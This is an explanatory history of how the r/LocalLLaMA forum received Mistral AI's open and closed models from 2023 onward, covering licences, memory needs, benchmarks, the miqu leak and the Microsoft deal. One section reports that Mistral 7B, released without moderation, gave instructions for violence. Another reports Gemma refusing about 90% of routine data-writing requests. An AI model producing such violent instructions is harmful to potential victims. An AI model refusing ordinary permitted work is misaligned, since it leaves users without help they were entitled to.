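# How r/LocalLLaMA Has Received Mistral AI, 2023 to 2026

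## The subreddit and its welcome for Mistral 7B and Mixtral 8x7B in 2023

r/LocalLLaMA is a forum on the website Reddit (a "subreddit") for people who run language models on their own computers instead of using a company's online service. It opened in March 2023 and takes its name from LLaMA, a family of models that Meta had released a few weeks earlier. Its stated purpose was to discuss Meta's model. In practice, as *A Software Engineering Perspective on Testing Large Language Models* (2024) notes, members also posted about technology policy, code and the models of other firms. By April 2025 the subreddit ranked in the top one percent of Reddit by size, according to Lee, Howison and colleagues (2026), in *Open AI in the Wild*, a study of its posts and comments up to January 2025.

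Mistral AI is a Paris company that three French researchers founded in April 2023. Arthur Mensch came from Google DeepMind, and Guillaume Lample and Timothée Lacroix came from Meta. The company released its first model, Mistral 7B, that September and its second, Mixtral 8x7B, in December. Anyone could download either for free.

Members of the subreddit wanted a model that stayed under their control. Lee and colleagues found them complaining that companies changed their online models without warning; one early ChatGPT user wrote that updates had broken established workflows "countless times". Members also valued privacy, especially if they handled code or medical conversations, and the freedom to experiment without paying for each request. One member calculated that processing 8 billion tokens (the word fragments in which models read and write) cost $20 in electricity at home and $400 through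 the cheapest online provider. Many also wanted models that would not refuse requests. They weighed these benefits against a difficult installation and results that were usually weaker than those of the best closed models.

### Open weights and open source

A language model consists mostly of weights, the billions of numbers produced by training. Anyone who has the weights can run the model and train it further. "Open weights" means that the developer lets anyone download them. Many people take "open source", an older term from software, to require everything needed to rebuild the product, which for a model includes the training data and training code. Mistral published the weights of both 2023 models under Apache 2.0, a licence that allows commercial use, modification and redistribution, but it did not publish the training data.

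Members of the subreddit argued persistently about how much the difference matters. Some of those whom Lee and colleagues call purists held that a model nobody can replicate is not open source. Others, just as protective of the term, argued that open-source software licences never required a program's icons to be open, only that users could substitute their own, and that weights could be treated the same way. A more pragmatic group had little patience with either position. Hardly anyone on the forum could afford to retrain a large model even with the data, and one member called the source of a language model "economically useless" compared with its weights.

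By the pragmatists' test, Mistral's terms were close to ideal. Mistral used the Apache 2.0 licence, which, unlike Meta's Llama licences, did not restrict certain uses or exclude certain competitors.

### Fitting a model into memory

A hobbyist's first practical question about a new model is whether it will fit. The weights have to sit in memory while the model runs, preferably in the fast memory of a graphics card, and a simple rule gives the space they need:

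memory in gigabytes = parameters in billions × bits per weight ÷ 8

Developers commonly publish weights at 16 bits each. Quantization stores them with fewer bits, with some loss of quality. For home use, 4 bits is a common choice. The table applies the rule to Mistral's two models and to Llama 2 70B, Meta's largest open-weights model of the time.

| Model | Parameters (billions) | Size at 16 bits | Size at 4 bits | Weights used per token at 4 bits |
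|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 7.3 | 14.6 GB | 3.7 GB | 3.7 GB |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 46.7 | 93.4 GB | 23.4 GB | 6.5 GB |
| Llama 2 70B | 70 | 140 GB | 35 GB | 35 GB |

The rule slightly underestimates the memory needed, because a running model also needs memory for the text it is processing and quantized files tend to exceed their nominal size. In *Many options for running Mistral models in your terminal using LLM*, the programmer Simon Willison (2023) describes downloading a 6-bit Mixtral file of 36 GB, where the rule gives 35 GB.

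Comments that Lee and colleagues quote mention Nvidia's RTX 3090, 3090 Ti and 4090, which have 24 GB of memory each, and in one case a pair of 48 GB professional cards. Several of these comments come from people offering to lend or explain their equipment, who were probably better equipped than most members. Mistral 7B left most of the memory on such cards free, and it also ran on much cheaper ones. Timm (2023), in *Mistral 7B, the LLM model that punches well above its weight*, told a separate hobbyist mailing list that 6 GB was enough, and reported about 130 tokens per second on a 3090. Mixtral at 4 bits took up nearly all of a 24 GB card and left almost no memory for the text, so the owner of a single card had to use fewer bits or move part of the model into the computer's ordinary memory.

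That second option was more practical than it sounds because Mixtral is a mixture of experts. In an ordinary "dense" model, every token passes through all the parameters. In Mixtral, each layer contains eight blocks called experts, and a small router picks two of them for each token and adds their outputs together. All tokens share the rest of the layer, so the model has 46.7 billion parameters in total rather than the 56 billion that "8x7B" suggests. About 12.9 billion are active for any one token, but all of them must stay in memory because the next token may use different experts.

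Interconnects, a newsletter on open models, described this in December 2023 as a trade of more memory for faster output. The trade favours a company with large graphics cards and many simultaneous users, but its benefit is less obvious for one person with one card. Speed at home, however, depends heavily on how fast the computer can move weights from memory to the processor. *Open at the Edge, Captured at the Center* (2026), a study of the program llama.cpp, explains that this often limits local use more than arithmetic does, so an ordinary processor with ordinary memory is a workable substitute for an expensive card. A mixture of experts moves fewer weights per token, so on a desktop whose memory delivers 50 GB a second, the last column of the table implies a ceiling of nearly 8 tokens a second for Mixtral and between 1 and 2 for Llama 2 70B.

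### Two torrent links

Mistral released its first model on 26 September 2023 by tweeting a magnet link, a string of characters that a file-sharing program can use to find a download. Mistral AI's *Mistral 7B* (2023), the release post published a day later, called it the most powerful language model for its size and said that it beat Llama 2 13B, a model with nearly twice the parameters, on every benchmark tested. The company said the model matched a Llama 2 more than three times as large on reasoning and comprehension, but only matched Llama 2 13B on tests of factual knowledge, probably because a small model can store fewer facts.

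The accompanying paper, *Mistral 7B* (2023), shows that the model's lead over Llama 2 13B varied by benchmark. Mistral 7B scored 52.2% to Llama 2 13B's 34.3% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, but 69.9% to 69.6% on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions.

Mistral released Mixtral 8x7B the same way on Friday 8 December, as an 87 GB torrent with no explanation. (The memory rule gives this size at 16 bits, counted in the binary gigabytes that computers often display.) Google had introduced its Gemini models that week with a polished video, which critics accused the company of editing to make the product look better, and VentureBeat emphasized the contrast between the two launches. Hobbyists spent the weekend trying to run and test the files before the standard tools supported them.

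On the Monday, Mistral AI's *Mixtral of experts* (2023) named the model, confirmed the Apache 2.0 licence and claimed better results than Llama 2 70B on most benchmarks, with six times faster output. Mistral also compared Mixtral with GPT-3.5, the OpenAI model behind the free version of ChatGPT. In the table that Willison reproduced, Mixtral leads by 70.6% to 70% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, and by 60.7% to 52.2% on a programming test, but trails by 8.30 to 8.32 on MT-Bench, a test of conversation. Willison warned that the comparisons might be cherry-picked.

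The claim had some outside support. The Decoder's *Mixtral 8x7B is currently the best open source LLM* (2023) reported that Mixtral stood just ahead of GPT-3.5 on a public leaderboard where people rate models' answers, with GPT-4 clearly in the lead. This mattered to people who wanted an assistant at home, because a model they could own had caught up with the one most of the public was using.

Epoch AI's *Mixtral 8x7B*, a page in the research group's model database, ranks Mixtral 5th of 33 tracked models at its release and 204th of 248 in 2026. Mistral retired the model in March 2025.

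### What members made of them

The subreddit's reaction is harder to establish than the benchmark scores. Willison (2024) reported that from about 25 June 2024, Reddit's instructions to automated crawlers barred all of them, apparently except Google's, so other search engines lost access to both new and old threads. Researchers rely on archives instead. Lee and colleagues drew 52,518 posts and 731,615 comments from two of them, Arctic Shift and Academic Torrents, and a smaller public collection, *LocalLLaMA-posts* (pszemraj), is on the model-sharing site Hugging Face. Even a complete archive would not show what all members thought. A post's score is its upvotes minus its downvotes, so it leaves out people who read but did not vote, and a high score on a release announcement may reflect interest in the news more than approval of the model. Comments have a similar bias, since in the heavily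 discussed threads that Lee and colleagues sampled, the median participant commented once and a small core wrote much of the rest. Reddit's users are also younger and more often male than the general public. Lee and colleagues sorted comments by theme, not by model, so their study is a good guide to the forum's habits but not to its opinion of any single release.

Members built on Mistral 7B. In one quoted comment, a member asks another how Mistral 7B OpenOrca compares with OpenHermes, now that "both models have been out for a while". Both are fine-tunes, models made by training an existing one further. The person asking takes the base model's quality for granted and wants to know which variant to use. For a hobbyist forum, that is a fair sign of acceptance, though it is only one comment.

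Sources outside the subreddit also show enthusiasm for the models. Hugging Face built its Zephyr chat models on Mistral 7B and, according to *A Comparative Study of Task Adaptation Techniques of Large Language Models* (2025), used them to argue that a fine-tuned 7B model could surpass much larger ones. Interconnects, whose author had worked on Zephyr, referred in December to a model "that everyone has loved recently" and noted the first Mixtral fine-tune two days after the torrent. Volunteers converted the models to smaller files. The best known, who used the name TheBloke, published quantized copies of both. In *Mistral 7B v0.1 GGUF*, TheBloke acknowledged a grant from Andreessen Horowitz, the venture capital firm that later led Mistral's December funding round.

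Members also ran their own tests. Lee and colleagues found 475 posts in a cluster devoted to comparing models, such as a thread titled "LLM Pro/Serious Use Comparison/Test: From 7B to 70B vs. ChatGPT!" Readers came to expect these comparisons, and in a 2024 comment one member asked a tester addressed as Wolfram whether two new Mistral models were next. The tests reflected members' suspicion of developers' numbers. When someone posted impressive benchmark results, experienced members looked for cherry-picked tasks and reported where the model had failed them.

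Mistral's own papers show why that was sensible. Mistral first reported a TriviaQA score of 69.9% for Mistral 7B, but three months later *Mixtral of Experts* (2024) listed the score as 62.5%. The company had run both evaluations on the same model, so the test conditions had presumably changed. The drop of about seven points is far larger than the 0.3 points by which Mistral 7B had beaten Llama 2 13B on that test. In 2023 Andrej Karpathy, a well-known researcher then at OpenAI, wrote that he trusted only two evaluations of language models, a public voting site and the r/LocalLLaMA comments section. He was partly joking, but the remark suggests that members' impressions carried weight outside the forum.

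VentureBeat quoted "a Reddit post" that called Mixtral a "scaled-down GPT-4", based on leaked claims that GPT-4 also sends each token to two experts. The comparison is often repeated, but it cannot be credited to r/LocalLLaMA, because VentureBeat did not name the forum and the post could have appeared in any of several on Reddit.

### Doubts about the training data

The most lasting complaint was about what Mistral did not publish. On 28 September 2023, a member of the separate LocalLLaMA community on Lemmy, an alternative to Reddit, warmly introduced the model in *Mistral 7B model* (2023). The post at first called the model truly open, but the member struck out the phrase after finding neither a dataset nor a paper. When the paper appeared in October, the member added that Mistral clearly did not want to publish any details about the training. The thread had 26 points and reflects one careful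 reader's view on a small forum, but the same issue divided purists from pragmatists on the subreddit.

Willison had the same reaction to the Mixtral paper in January 2024, calling the lack of information about training data "unsurprising but disappointing". Interconnects mentioned rumours that Mistral trained on text generated by GPT-4, but considered them beside the point.

Undisclosed training data matters little to people who only want to run a model. It matters more to anyone who wants to trust the benchmarks, because outsiders cannot check whether the data included the test questions. Users also have to guess at gaps in what a model knows. A Finnish-speaking member of the subreddit, writing some time after Mixtral's release, listed Mistral among the developers whose open models "mainly just support English or Chinese". Mistral had advertised that Mixtral could handle five European languages,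 but Finnish was not one of them.

Interconnects was more worried about how Mixtral was released than about the secrecy. Before official support arrived, people were loading unofficial copies with a setting that lets code bundled with a model run on the user's machine. This gave attackers a good opportunity to spread malware that weekend.

### The safety criticism

Mistral also released Mistral 7B without safety measures, and at first did not mention their absence. Paul Röttger, an AI safety researcher, compiled the model's answers to 178 questions. 404 Media's *$260 Million AI Company Releases Undeletable Chatbot That Gives Detailed Instructions* drew on that list and its own testing to report that the model would explain how to kill one's spouse and discuss the benefits of ethnic cleansing. The model was inconsistent, giving seven steps for attacking a woman in the street but refusing to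 explain how to beat one's wife and suggesting a therapist instead. Mistral could not withdraw the model because the file was circulating as a torrent.

After Röttger published his findings, Mistral added a statement to its release page that the chat version "does not have any moderation mechanism". Röttger's main objection was that, before that, "safety was not evaluated or even mentioned in their public comms". He told 404 Media that a well-funded company should be open about safety or the lack of it, particularly when presenting its model as an alternative to Llama 2, whose developers had made safety a central aim.

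Mistral AI had already made the opposing case in *Bringing open AI models to the frontier* (2023), published with the model. It argued that anyone who holds the weights can set their own guardrails instead of accepting "the choices and biases of black-box model providers", and that outsiders can inspect an open model for flaws. Many members of the subreddit would have agreed. Lee and colleagues quote one who compared a model restricted for safety to "a dull knife that can't cut", and they describe steady demand for "uncensored" fine-tunes for uses including horror fiction and erotic role-play. Members also argued that bad actors would exist whatever models were available. They disagreed about risk, however. Lee and colleagues coded 14 passages that rated it high and 14 that rated it low, although their example of a high rating concerns companies selling artificial companionship, not dangerous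 instructions.

Two arguments on the permissive side have some force. The first is that such a model repeats what is already on the internet. 404 Media replied that a search engine does not simply hand the material over. When its reporter typed a question about killing one's wife into Google, the first result was a domestic violence hotline. The second, stronger argument is that safety training in an open-weights model is easy to undo. Hobbyists were already circulating models with the refusals removed, so a Mistral 7B that refused more would probably have had an unrestricted copy within days.

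Neither argument addresses Röttger's complaint. He wanted Mistral to test the model and tell people what it found, which would not have restricted users' freedom. People planning to add their own guardrails especially need that information. By December Mistral had partly addressed the concern about safety. When it released Mixtral, it said developers could prompt the model to refuse certain outputs. Its paid service also offered a safe mode, which, as Interconnects explained, added to each request an instruction to behave safely. People who ran the downloaded weights at home could write such an instruction themselves or leave it out.

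## Mistral's first closed models and the Microsoft deal, December 2023 to February 2024

Mistral began withholding weights the same week it released Mixtral 8x7B. In December 2023 it opened a waiting list for a paid API for its models. Willison noted that the service listed Mistral 7B as "Mistral-tiny" and Mixtral as "Mistral-small". Above them it offered a third model, Mistral Medium, whose weights Mistral did not publish. Mistral claimed Medium was competitive with GPT-4.

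Members of r/LocalLLaMA could use Mistral Medium only by sending text to someone else's servers, which many had joined the forum to avoid. The model still "debuted quietly", according to *Mistral AI Extends Its Portfolio*, an article on the education site DeepLearning.AI. Mixtral, which anyone could download that week, probably drew most of the attention.

### The miqu leak

Around 28 January 2024, a user called "Miqu Dev" uploaded a set of files named miqu-1-70b to Hugging Face (Gao, 2024, *Where does Miqu come from?*). A link also appeared on the anonymous message board 4chan, according to The Decoder's *Unintentional AI leak from Mistral becomes an unexpected powerhouse*. People who tried the model soon suspected it came from Mistral.

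One clue was miqu's prompt format, the set of markers that show where the user's message begins and ends. A chat model usually answers best in the format it was trained on. Gao reports that several posts on the model's Hugging Face page pointed to miqu's format. The clue was weak, since anyone fine-tuning a model can copy Mistral's format.

Benchmarks were the other clue. The Decoder reported that in most early tests miqu equalled or beat Mixtral, then Mistral's strongest open model. In some it beat Mistral Medium, and in one it beat every model except GPT-4. Few organisations could have trained such a model, so the results narrowed the field but didn't establish who had made it. VentureBeat's *Mistral CEO confirms ‘leak’ of new open source AI model* reported that some users wondered whether Mistral had leaked the files itself, given its habit of releasing models without explanation. Gao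 places the discussion of the format on Hugging Face, and The Decoder credits the tests only to "the community", so it is unclear how much of this investigation r/LocalLLaMA's members did.

On 31 January, Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed on X that the model was an old one of Mistral's, leaked by an "over-enthusiastic employee" of an early-access customer (TechBriefly, 2024). The leaked files were quantized and watermarked with a hidden mark of their source. He said Mistral had retrained the model from Meta's Llama 2 as soon as it had access to its full computing cluster, to start working with a few selected customers. That training finished on the day Mistral 7B came out. Mensch added that the company had made good progress since.

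His post did not make clear whether miqu was Mistral Medium. "An old model" for early customers could mean a first version of Medium or a predecessor, and one hobbyist on Hugging Face described miqu only as "allegedly an early mistral medium". Miqu's test results were consistent with either possibility.

Mistral had built miqu on Llama 2 70B, so it needed about as much memory as that model, which at 4 bits meant two 24 GB graphics cards. Quantized weights are awkward to train further, so hobbyists converted miqu's back to a higher-precision format. This made the files easier to modify but could not restore the detail that quantization had removed. Hobbyists then built new models from the converted weights. Hugging Face's *miqu 1 103b GGUF* describes one with 103 billion parameters, which its maker produced by interleaving miqu's layers with copies of themselves. Two larger related models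 had 120 billion parameters.

None of these people had permission from Mistral. The maker of one fine-tune offered the changes freely but acknowledged that the files also contained the leaked model. In *Ethical issue(s)*, a discussion on miqu's Hugging Face page, one user compared the leak to finding cheat codes and conceded that using it was "kinda not playing by the rules". The user also argued that removing the files was pointless once people had copies, and that Mistral did not seem to care.

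Members of the subreddit cared where files came from, at least in principle. Lee and colleagues quote one member who, in an argument about regulation, contrasted trusted sources such as Hugging Face with "a random torrent". Miqu fell between the two, since it was hosted on a familiar site but nobody knew who had uploaded it.

The leak also complicated Mistral's position on openness. The company had built a model for selected customers from weights that Meta gave away, and hobbyists obtained that model only because an employee of one customer leaked it.

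### The announcements of 26 February

On 26 February 2024, Mistral announced Mistral Large, its new flagship model, and Mistral Small, a cheaper model for tasks that needed quick answers. It did not publish the weights of either. The name Mistral Small was confusing because in December "Mistral-small" had meant Mixtral, whose weights were public. The company also launched Le Chat, a chatbot meant to compete with ChatGPT.

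The same day, Microsoft announced a multi-year partnership with Mistral. According to The Decoder's *Microsoft and French AI startup Mistral announce collaboration* (2024), Microsoft would provide computing power on Azure, its cloud service, for training and running Mistral's models, and would sell access to Mistral's commercial models there. The two companies would also explore building specialised models for selected customers, including European public bodies. At first, customers could use Mistral Large only through Azure and Mistral's own platform.

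Microsoft also invested €15 million, or about $16.3 million. SiliconANGLE's *Now a Microsoft partner, Mistral AI challenges OpenAI with three new LLMs* (2024) observed that the companies had played this down, and explained that the money would convert into shares at Mistral's next funding round. Mensch called the instrument a "small convertible note", which is a loan that the lender exchanges for shares later. Investors had recently valued Mistral at nearly $2 billion. At that price $16.3 million would buy about 0.8% of the company, and at a higher price it would buy less. (In March the news site Windows Report called the arrangement a $2.1 billion partnership, probably by confusing the investment with the valuation.)

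Both companies had a commercial reason to agree. The partnership could reduce Microsoft's dependence on OpenAI, the Associated Press wrote in Fortune's *Microsoft just invested in the OpenAI of Europe* (2024). Azure helped Mistral sell to large companies, which often have to complete procurement and risk checks before they can use a new supplier. Customers already on Azure could skip much of that. Mensch later told the investor Elad Gil, in *Discussion w Arthur Mensch, CEO of Mistral AI*, that putting Mistral Large on Azure brought in about 1,000 customers almost at once.

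### The missing threads

Searches found no r/LocalLLaMA threads from 26 to 29 February, so this section can't report titles, scores or comments from either side for those days. Reddit's later restrictions on search engines are a likely reason. The archives that Lee and colleagues used cover February, so anyone using them could probably recover the discussion.

Sifted's *Mistral’s deal with Microsoft is causing controversy* (2024) quoted two comments, "It is so over" and "GREED", from "an open source subreddit" that it did not name. The subreddit might have been r/LocalLLaMA. Even if it was, two comments chosen for an article about a controversy would be weak evidence of the balance of opinion there.

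Windows Report's *Despite its partnership with Microsoft, Mistral promises to keep its AI open-source* (2024) quoted longer comments on 14 March, again without naming the subreddit. One person asked Mistral to release the weights under non-commercial terms, so that people could use the models at home while businesses still had to pay. Another called it "silly" to claim to be transparent while refusing even to state the size of the closed models.

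Lee and colleagues give firmer evidence of how the subreddit's members viewed commercial motives in general. The members in their sample did not consider these motives inherently malicious. They cared more that companies stayed invested in open models and that both sides benefited. Many of these members also sold services built on open models. One defended Meta against criticism of its licence by saying that the company did not "owe it to anyone" to release its models. People who reasoned this way could accept Mistral selling a closed model as long as it kept releasing good open ones.

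Meta and Mistral had different incentives, however. Members explained Meta's generosity partly as an attempt to "commoditize the complement", giving one product away to increase demand for another that makes money. Meta makes money from advertising and can afford to make models cheap. Mistral sold access to models, so a strong free model could take customers from its paid ones. A member who trusted Meta's motives therefore had reason to be more cautious about Mistral's.

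### The complaint about openness

The critics' first premise, that Mistral's best model was now closed, was true. Mistral Small, the cheaper new model, was also closed, and it outperformed Mixtral 8x7B and responded faster, according to Weights & Biases' *Mistral AI Partners with Microsoft and Unveils New Models*. People who wanted to run Mistral's models at home were therefore behind even its budget product. Mistral's defenders could reply that the two Apache 2.0 models were still available and that the February announcements didn't affect anyone's right to use them. Hobbyists could keep the models they had, but they were worried about the next release.

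Mensch addressed that worry on 28 February. In posts on X reported by The Hindu and The Decoder, he dismissed "creative interpretations" of the deal and said Mistral was still committed to leading open-weights models. He asked for patience because computing power was short, writing that "1.5k H100s only got us this far" (the H100 was then Nvidia's main chip for training AI). He gave no date and did not promise to open Mistral Large, but in April Mistral released the weights of a larger model, Mixtral 8x22B, under Apache 2.0.

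The shortage of chips was also the best argument for selling some models. Andreas Goeldi, a partner at the Swiss investment firm b2venture, told Sifted that open source is hard to make money from and that Mistral had to find a way to make people pay. A subreddit member quoted by Lee and colleagues said that building a good model was no longer possible "in a garage or a small university lab" and wondered how poorly funded open projects could compete. On this view, closed models could pay for open ones, and Azure's computing power might speed up the open models' development. Mensch made the same case to *Le Monde*, promising that Mistral would keep "two product ranges". The argument justifies having a paid product, but Mistral would still decide with each release how good the free one would be.

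Critics also objected that wording about a commitment to open models had disappeared from Mistral's homepage around the time of the launch. Archived copies of the page would be needed to confirm when it changed and whether, and when, Mistral restored the wording. The change matters mostly as a sign of intent, but it is a weak sign because companies often rewrite their homepages for a launch. Mensch's statement on 28 February is better evidence of what the company was prepared to promise, and its later releases are stronger evidence than either.

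The partnership with Microsoft troubled people because Mistral had presented itself as Europe's alternative to a few American companies. In its 2023 pitch to investors, seen by Sifted, Mistral warned that "an oligopoly is shaping up" and that all the major companies in it were American. Eight months after Sifted saw the pitch, Mistral was relying on one of the largest of those companies for computing power and sales. Yann Lechelle, a former head of the French cloud company Scaleway, called the deal "one large step for Mistral, one giant leap for Microsoft". The European Commission said it would examine the partnership under competition rules.

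Mensch replied that Mistral remained an independent European company, that Microsoft was a reseller and that its investment was small. A stake of less than 1% would give Microsoft little formal control, which supports his claim of independence. But the critics were mainly concerned that Mistral would depend on Microsoft, which could happen however small the stake was. Mistral's freedom would be limited if it could not train its next model or reach its customers without Azure. Mensch said that similar partnerships would follow, which would reduce that risk.

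The comparison with OpenAI combined these complaints. OpenAI began as a non-profit laboratory that promised to share its work, then stopped publishing the weights of its best language models and took large investments from Microsoft. Sifted described Mistral's arrangement as very similar and noted that OpenAI was the only other AI company with this kind of Microsoft distribution deal. But OpenAI had received more than $10 billion from Microsoft, roughly 600 times what Mistral received. Mistral had also planned from the start to sell commercial models alongside its free ones, as Sifted acknowledged, so it broke no promise to open everything. The comparison was more persuasive as a warning that once closed models bring in most of the money, each open release becomes harder to justify to investors, whatever the founders intended.

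A year later, Fortune (2025) recalled that the partnership had led people to accuse Mistral of abandoning its open-source ethos. Mensch was still denying this.

### The AI Act

The deal also revived a dispute about the AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence. During the final negotiations in late 2023, Mistral argued that the law should regulate uses of AI, not general-purpose models. The French government pressed for lighter rules on model developers, partly to protect young European companies. After the Microsoft announcement, critics in the European Parliament accused Mistral of using its standing as a European, open-source company to win concessions that would also help a large American one.

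Mistral's position on the law can be defended regardless of the Microsoft deal, because if the danger lies mainly in how people use a model, rules on uses make sense whoever sells it. Mensch's points about independence and the small investment also count against the idea that Mistral had been acting for Microsoft. The critics had a better point about candour. Lawmakers had heard a case for protecting an independent European company, and they might have weighed it differently had they known that a partnership with Microsoft was coming. How serious that is depends on when the two companies began to talk.

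### The complaint about quality

Some people were also disappointed with Mistral Large's performance. The model scored 81.2% on the MMLU exam, about 5 points below OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo. Smol AI, a newsletter that uses software to summarise AI discussions, titled its issue "Mistral Large disappoints". It reported a mixed reception on Discord, a chat service, where users compared the model's price and performance with GPT-4 Turbo's and doubted that Mistral would release it openly. The subreddit's members may have judged the model differently.

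Mistral had claimed that the model was second only to GPT-4 among models available through an API, according to *Mistral Large*, a summary on the DAIR.AI learning site. Later comparisons broadly support this. Epoch AI's *Mistral Large* ranks it third of the 43 models the group tracked when the model was released, using an index that combines many benchmarks. The table gives that index and three of the underlying tests.

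| Test | Mistral Large, Feb 2024 | Mixtral 8x7B, Dec 2023 | OpenAI model, Jan 2024 | Anthropic model, July 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's combined index | 120 | 113 | 125 | 117 |
| Hard competition mathematics | 24% | 10% | 40% | 12% |
| Graduate-level science | 39% | 31% | 42% | 35% |
| MMLU | 69% | 71% | 80% | 79% |

Mistral Large was well ahead of Mixtral in mathematics and science, but OpenAI's model had a large lead over both in mathematics. In the MMLU row, Mistral Large is 12 points below the 81.2% reported at launch and slightly below Mixtral, whose figure matches the one Mistral published. The MMLU scores probably come from tests run under different conditions, so they are a poor basis for ranking the models.

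Mistral Large could rank third and still disappoint people choosing a paid service, because they cared how far it was behind the best model and what it cost, while the ranking showed only how many models were better. The Decoder suggested that European businesses had another reason to choose it, because a European model on European servers could ease their worries about data protection.

Hobbyists had less to gain from Mistral Large. They could use it only through a company's servers, so it gave them neither privacy nor control. If they were going to send their text to a company anyway, GPT-4 Turbo gave better answers.

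## Restricted licences and the return to Apache 2.0, April 2024 to mid-2025

In April 2024, six weeks after announcing its closed flagship, Mistral tweeted another magnet link. *Mistral tweet a magnet link for mixtral-8x22b* (Willison, 2024) gives the download size as 281 GB. The download contained Mixtral 8x22B, a much larger relative of the 2023 mixture-of-experts model, again under Apache 2.0. This gave hobbyists who had worried in February about the next release reason to relax. Seven weeks later, on 29 May, Mistral published the weights of Codestral 22B, a model for writing code, under a new licence that ruled out commercial use.

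Mistral's models were now either licensed under Apache 2.0, released with open weights under a restricted licence, or closed. The table's last column uses the same memory rule as before.

| Model | Released | Parameters (billions) | Terms | Size at 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral 8x22B | April 2024 | 141 | Apache 2.0 | 70.5 GB |
| Codestral 22B | May 2024 | 22 | Non-production licence | 11 GB |
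| Mistral NeMo | July 2024 | 12 | Apache 2.0 | 6 GB |
| Mistral Large 2 | July 2024 | 123 | Research licence | 61.5 GB |
| Ministral 8B | October 2024 | 8 | Research licence | 4 GB |
| Ministral 3B | October 2024 | 3 | Closed | no download |
| Mistral Small 3 | January 2025 | 24 | Apache 2.0 | 12 GB |
| Mistral Medium 3 | May 2025 | not published | Closed | no download |

The subreddit's reaction is best documented for July 2024. Searches found no r/LocalLLaMA launch threads for Mixtral 8x22B, Codestral 22B, the Ministral pair, Mistral Small 3 or Mistral Medium 3. Much of the July evidence comes from Smol AI's newsletter, AI News (2024). Its summaries are machine-written, so the comments it quotes are better evidence than its paraphrases.

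### What each licence allowed

Apache 2.0 let hobbyists, fine-tuners and small businesses alike use, alter and sell a model without asking Mistral.

Codestral's non-production licence restricted hobbyists little, since it allowed personal use, research and testing. Fine-tuners could modify the model, but the same limits applied to their modified versions. Willison, in *Codestral*, called the licence "extremely restrictive" and quoted the main clause, which barred anyone from supplying the model or a derivative in the course of a commercial activity, even free of charge. A company therefore could not put a free demo of its own Codestral fine-tune on its website.

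ETCentric, citing TechCrunch, reported that the licence also prohibited commercial use of the code Codestral wrote and barred employees from using the model in their company's business. This was a severe limit for a coding model, because many people write code for a living. A freelance programmer could run Codestral on a graphics card at home but could not use it for client work.

Mistral AI explained that other companies were building high-margin products with its models, and that this "sometimes fails to contribute to our success, research, and independence". That is a reasonable complaint about a company that sells access to a model it did not pay to train. It is a weaker reason to stop a five-person firm from using Codestral on its own code, because the only customer Mistral might lose is the firm itself.

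Mistral released Mistral Large 2 under a similar research licence. Businesses could pay per request through Mistral's API, but NVIDIA's *mistralai / mistral-2-large-instruct* states that they needed a separate commercial licence to run the model themselves. Mistral could hardly see what individuals did with the weights at home, so in practice both restricted licences mattered most to people who wanted to publish, host or sell something.

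Hobbyists and fine-tuners could not get the weights of the closed models. A small business could buy API access to them, but had to accept that Mistral might change or retire a model.

### Mixtral 8x22B and the two Codestrals

Apache 2.0 removed the legal obstacles to using Mixtral 8x22B, but its size made it hard to run. At 4 bits, the weights would almost fill three 24 GB graphics cards. The alternative was to run it from ordinary memory, where the mixture-of-experts design helped because the model uses only 39 billion of its 141 billion parameters for each token, according to Mistral AI's *Cheaper, Better, Faster, Stronger* (2024). That is about 19.5 GB of weights at 4 bits, so a desktop that reads 50 GB a second from memory could produce at most two or three tokens a second.

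Some members did adopt Mixtral 8x22B. In late July, people complained in a thread titled "Anthropic Claude could block you whenever they want" (score 84) that Anthropic had banned them from its closed models without explanation, sometimes within minutes of opening an account. AI News' *AlphaProof + AlphaGeometry2 reach 1 point short of IMO Gold* (2024) reported that some had moved their work to Mixtral 8x22B or Meta's Llama 3.1 70B. Fine-tuners also used Mixtral 8x22B. In April, AI News noted that one of its fine-tunes, WizardLM-2 8x22B, had done well in tests posted on Reddit, but did not name the subreddit.

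Codestral 22B was far easier to fit, at 11 GB, but AI News' Reddit summary for its release day includes no thread about it. The reactions in that issue come from Discord, where people liked that the model covered more than 80 programming languages and discussed how to balance openness against making money. In *License*, a Hugging Face discussion, mrfakename asked whether Mistral would switch to Apache, and someone replied by quoting the usage clause and advising, "Stay away from these models".

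Mistral released a second code model, Codestral Mamba, on 16 July, this time under Apache 2.0. It had 7 billion parameters and used Mamba, a design in which the work needed for each new token does not grow with the length of the text, which makes it attractive for long code files. The subreddit's thread on it scored 216, the highest of the July threads discussed here, and drew 72 comments. The unusual design and the licence were both reasons to vote for it, and it is unclear from the score how much each contributed.

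### A ranking the day before NeMo

In mid-July 2024, a member asked the subreddit "what are the best models for their size?", when the model that had made Mistral's name was ten months old. The member wanted personal experience of the models' reasoning ability, not leaderboard positions. The thread was modest, with a score of 60 and 46 comments. AI News' *Gemma 2 tops /r/LocalLlama vibe check* (2024) counted the mentions: 18 for Google's Gemma 2, 10 for Meta's Llama 3, 9 for Mistral, 6 for Microsoft's Phi 3 and 5 for Alibaba's Qwen.

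Third place slightly overstates how highly commenters rated Mistral. AI News quotes three comments in Mistral's favour, but two of them concede that a rival is better. One commenter loved the latest Mistral 7B but thought it was "not even close to Gemma 9B", adding in Mistral's defence that its model had come out much earlier. Another loved it "even if gemma 8b and phi medium seems better". The third chose Mistral 7B over "the MoE one" because they lacked the hardware, the usual problem with the Mixtral models.

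Gemma had also become a competitor in French, where Mistral might have expected an advantage. One member praised the 9B version as very good in French for its size and ran it as a Discord bot in 3 or 4 GB of graphics memory. Members complained most about Gemma's refusals. One who asked it to write questions and answers from paragraphs of text, a routine way of making training data, said it had refused 90% of the time.

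These were mentions in one small thread rather than votes, and one comment could name several models. Still, the comments suggest that members were fond of Mistral but ready to switch to a better model.

### Mistral NeMo

Mistral released NeMo the next day. Mistral AI's *Mistral NeMo* (2024) presented the 12B model, built with Nvidia, as a direct replacement in any system using Mistral 7B. The company released base and chat versions under Apache 2.0. In *Mistral NeMo*, Willison welcomed the licence after Codestral 22B's more restrictive one and noted that Mistral's own benchmarks put NeMo slightly ahead of Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3 8B, both smaller models.

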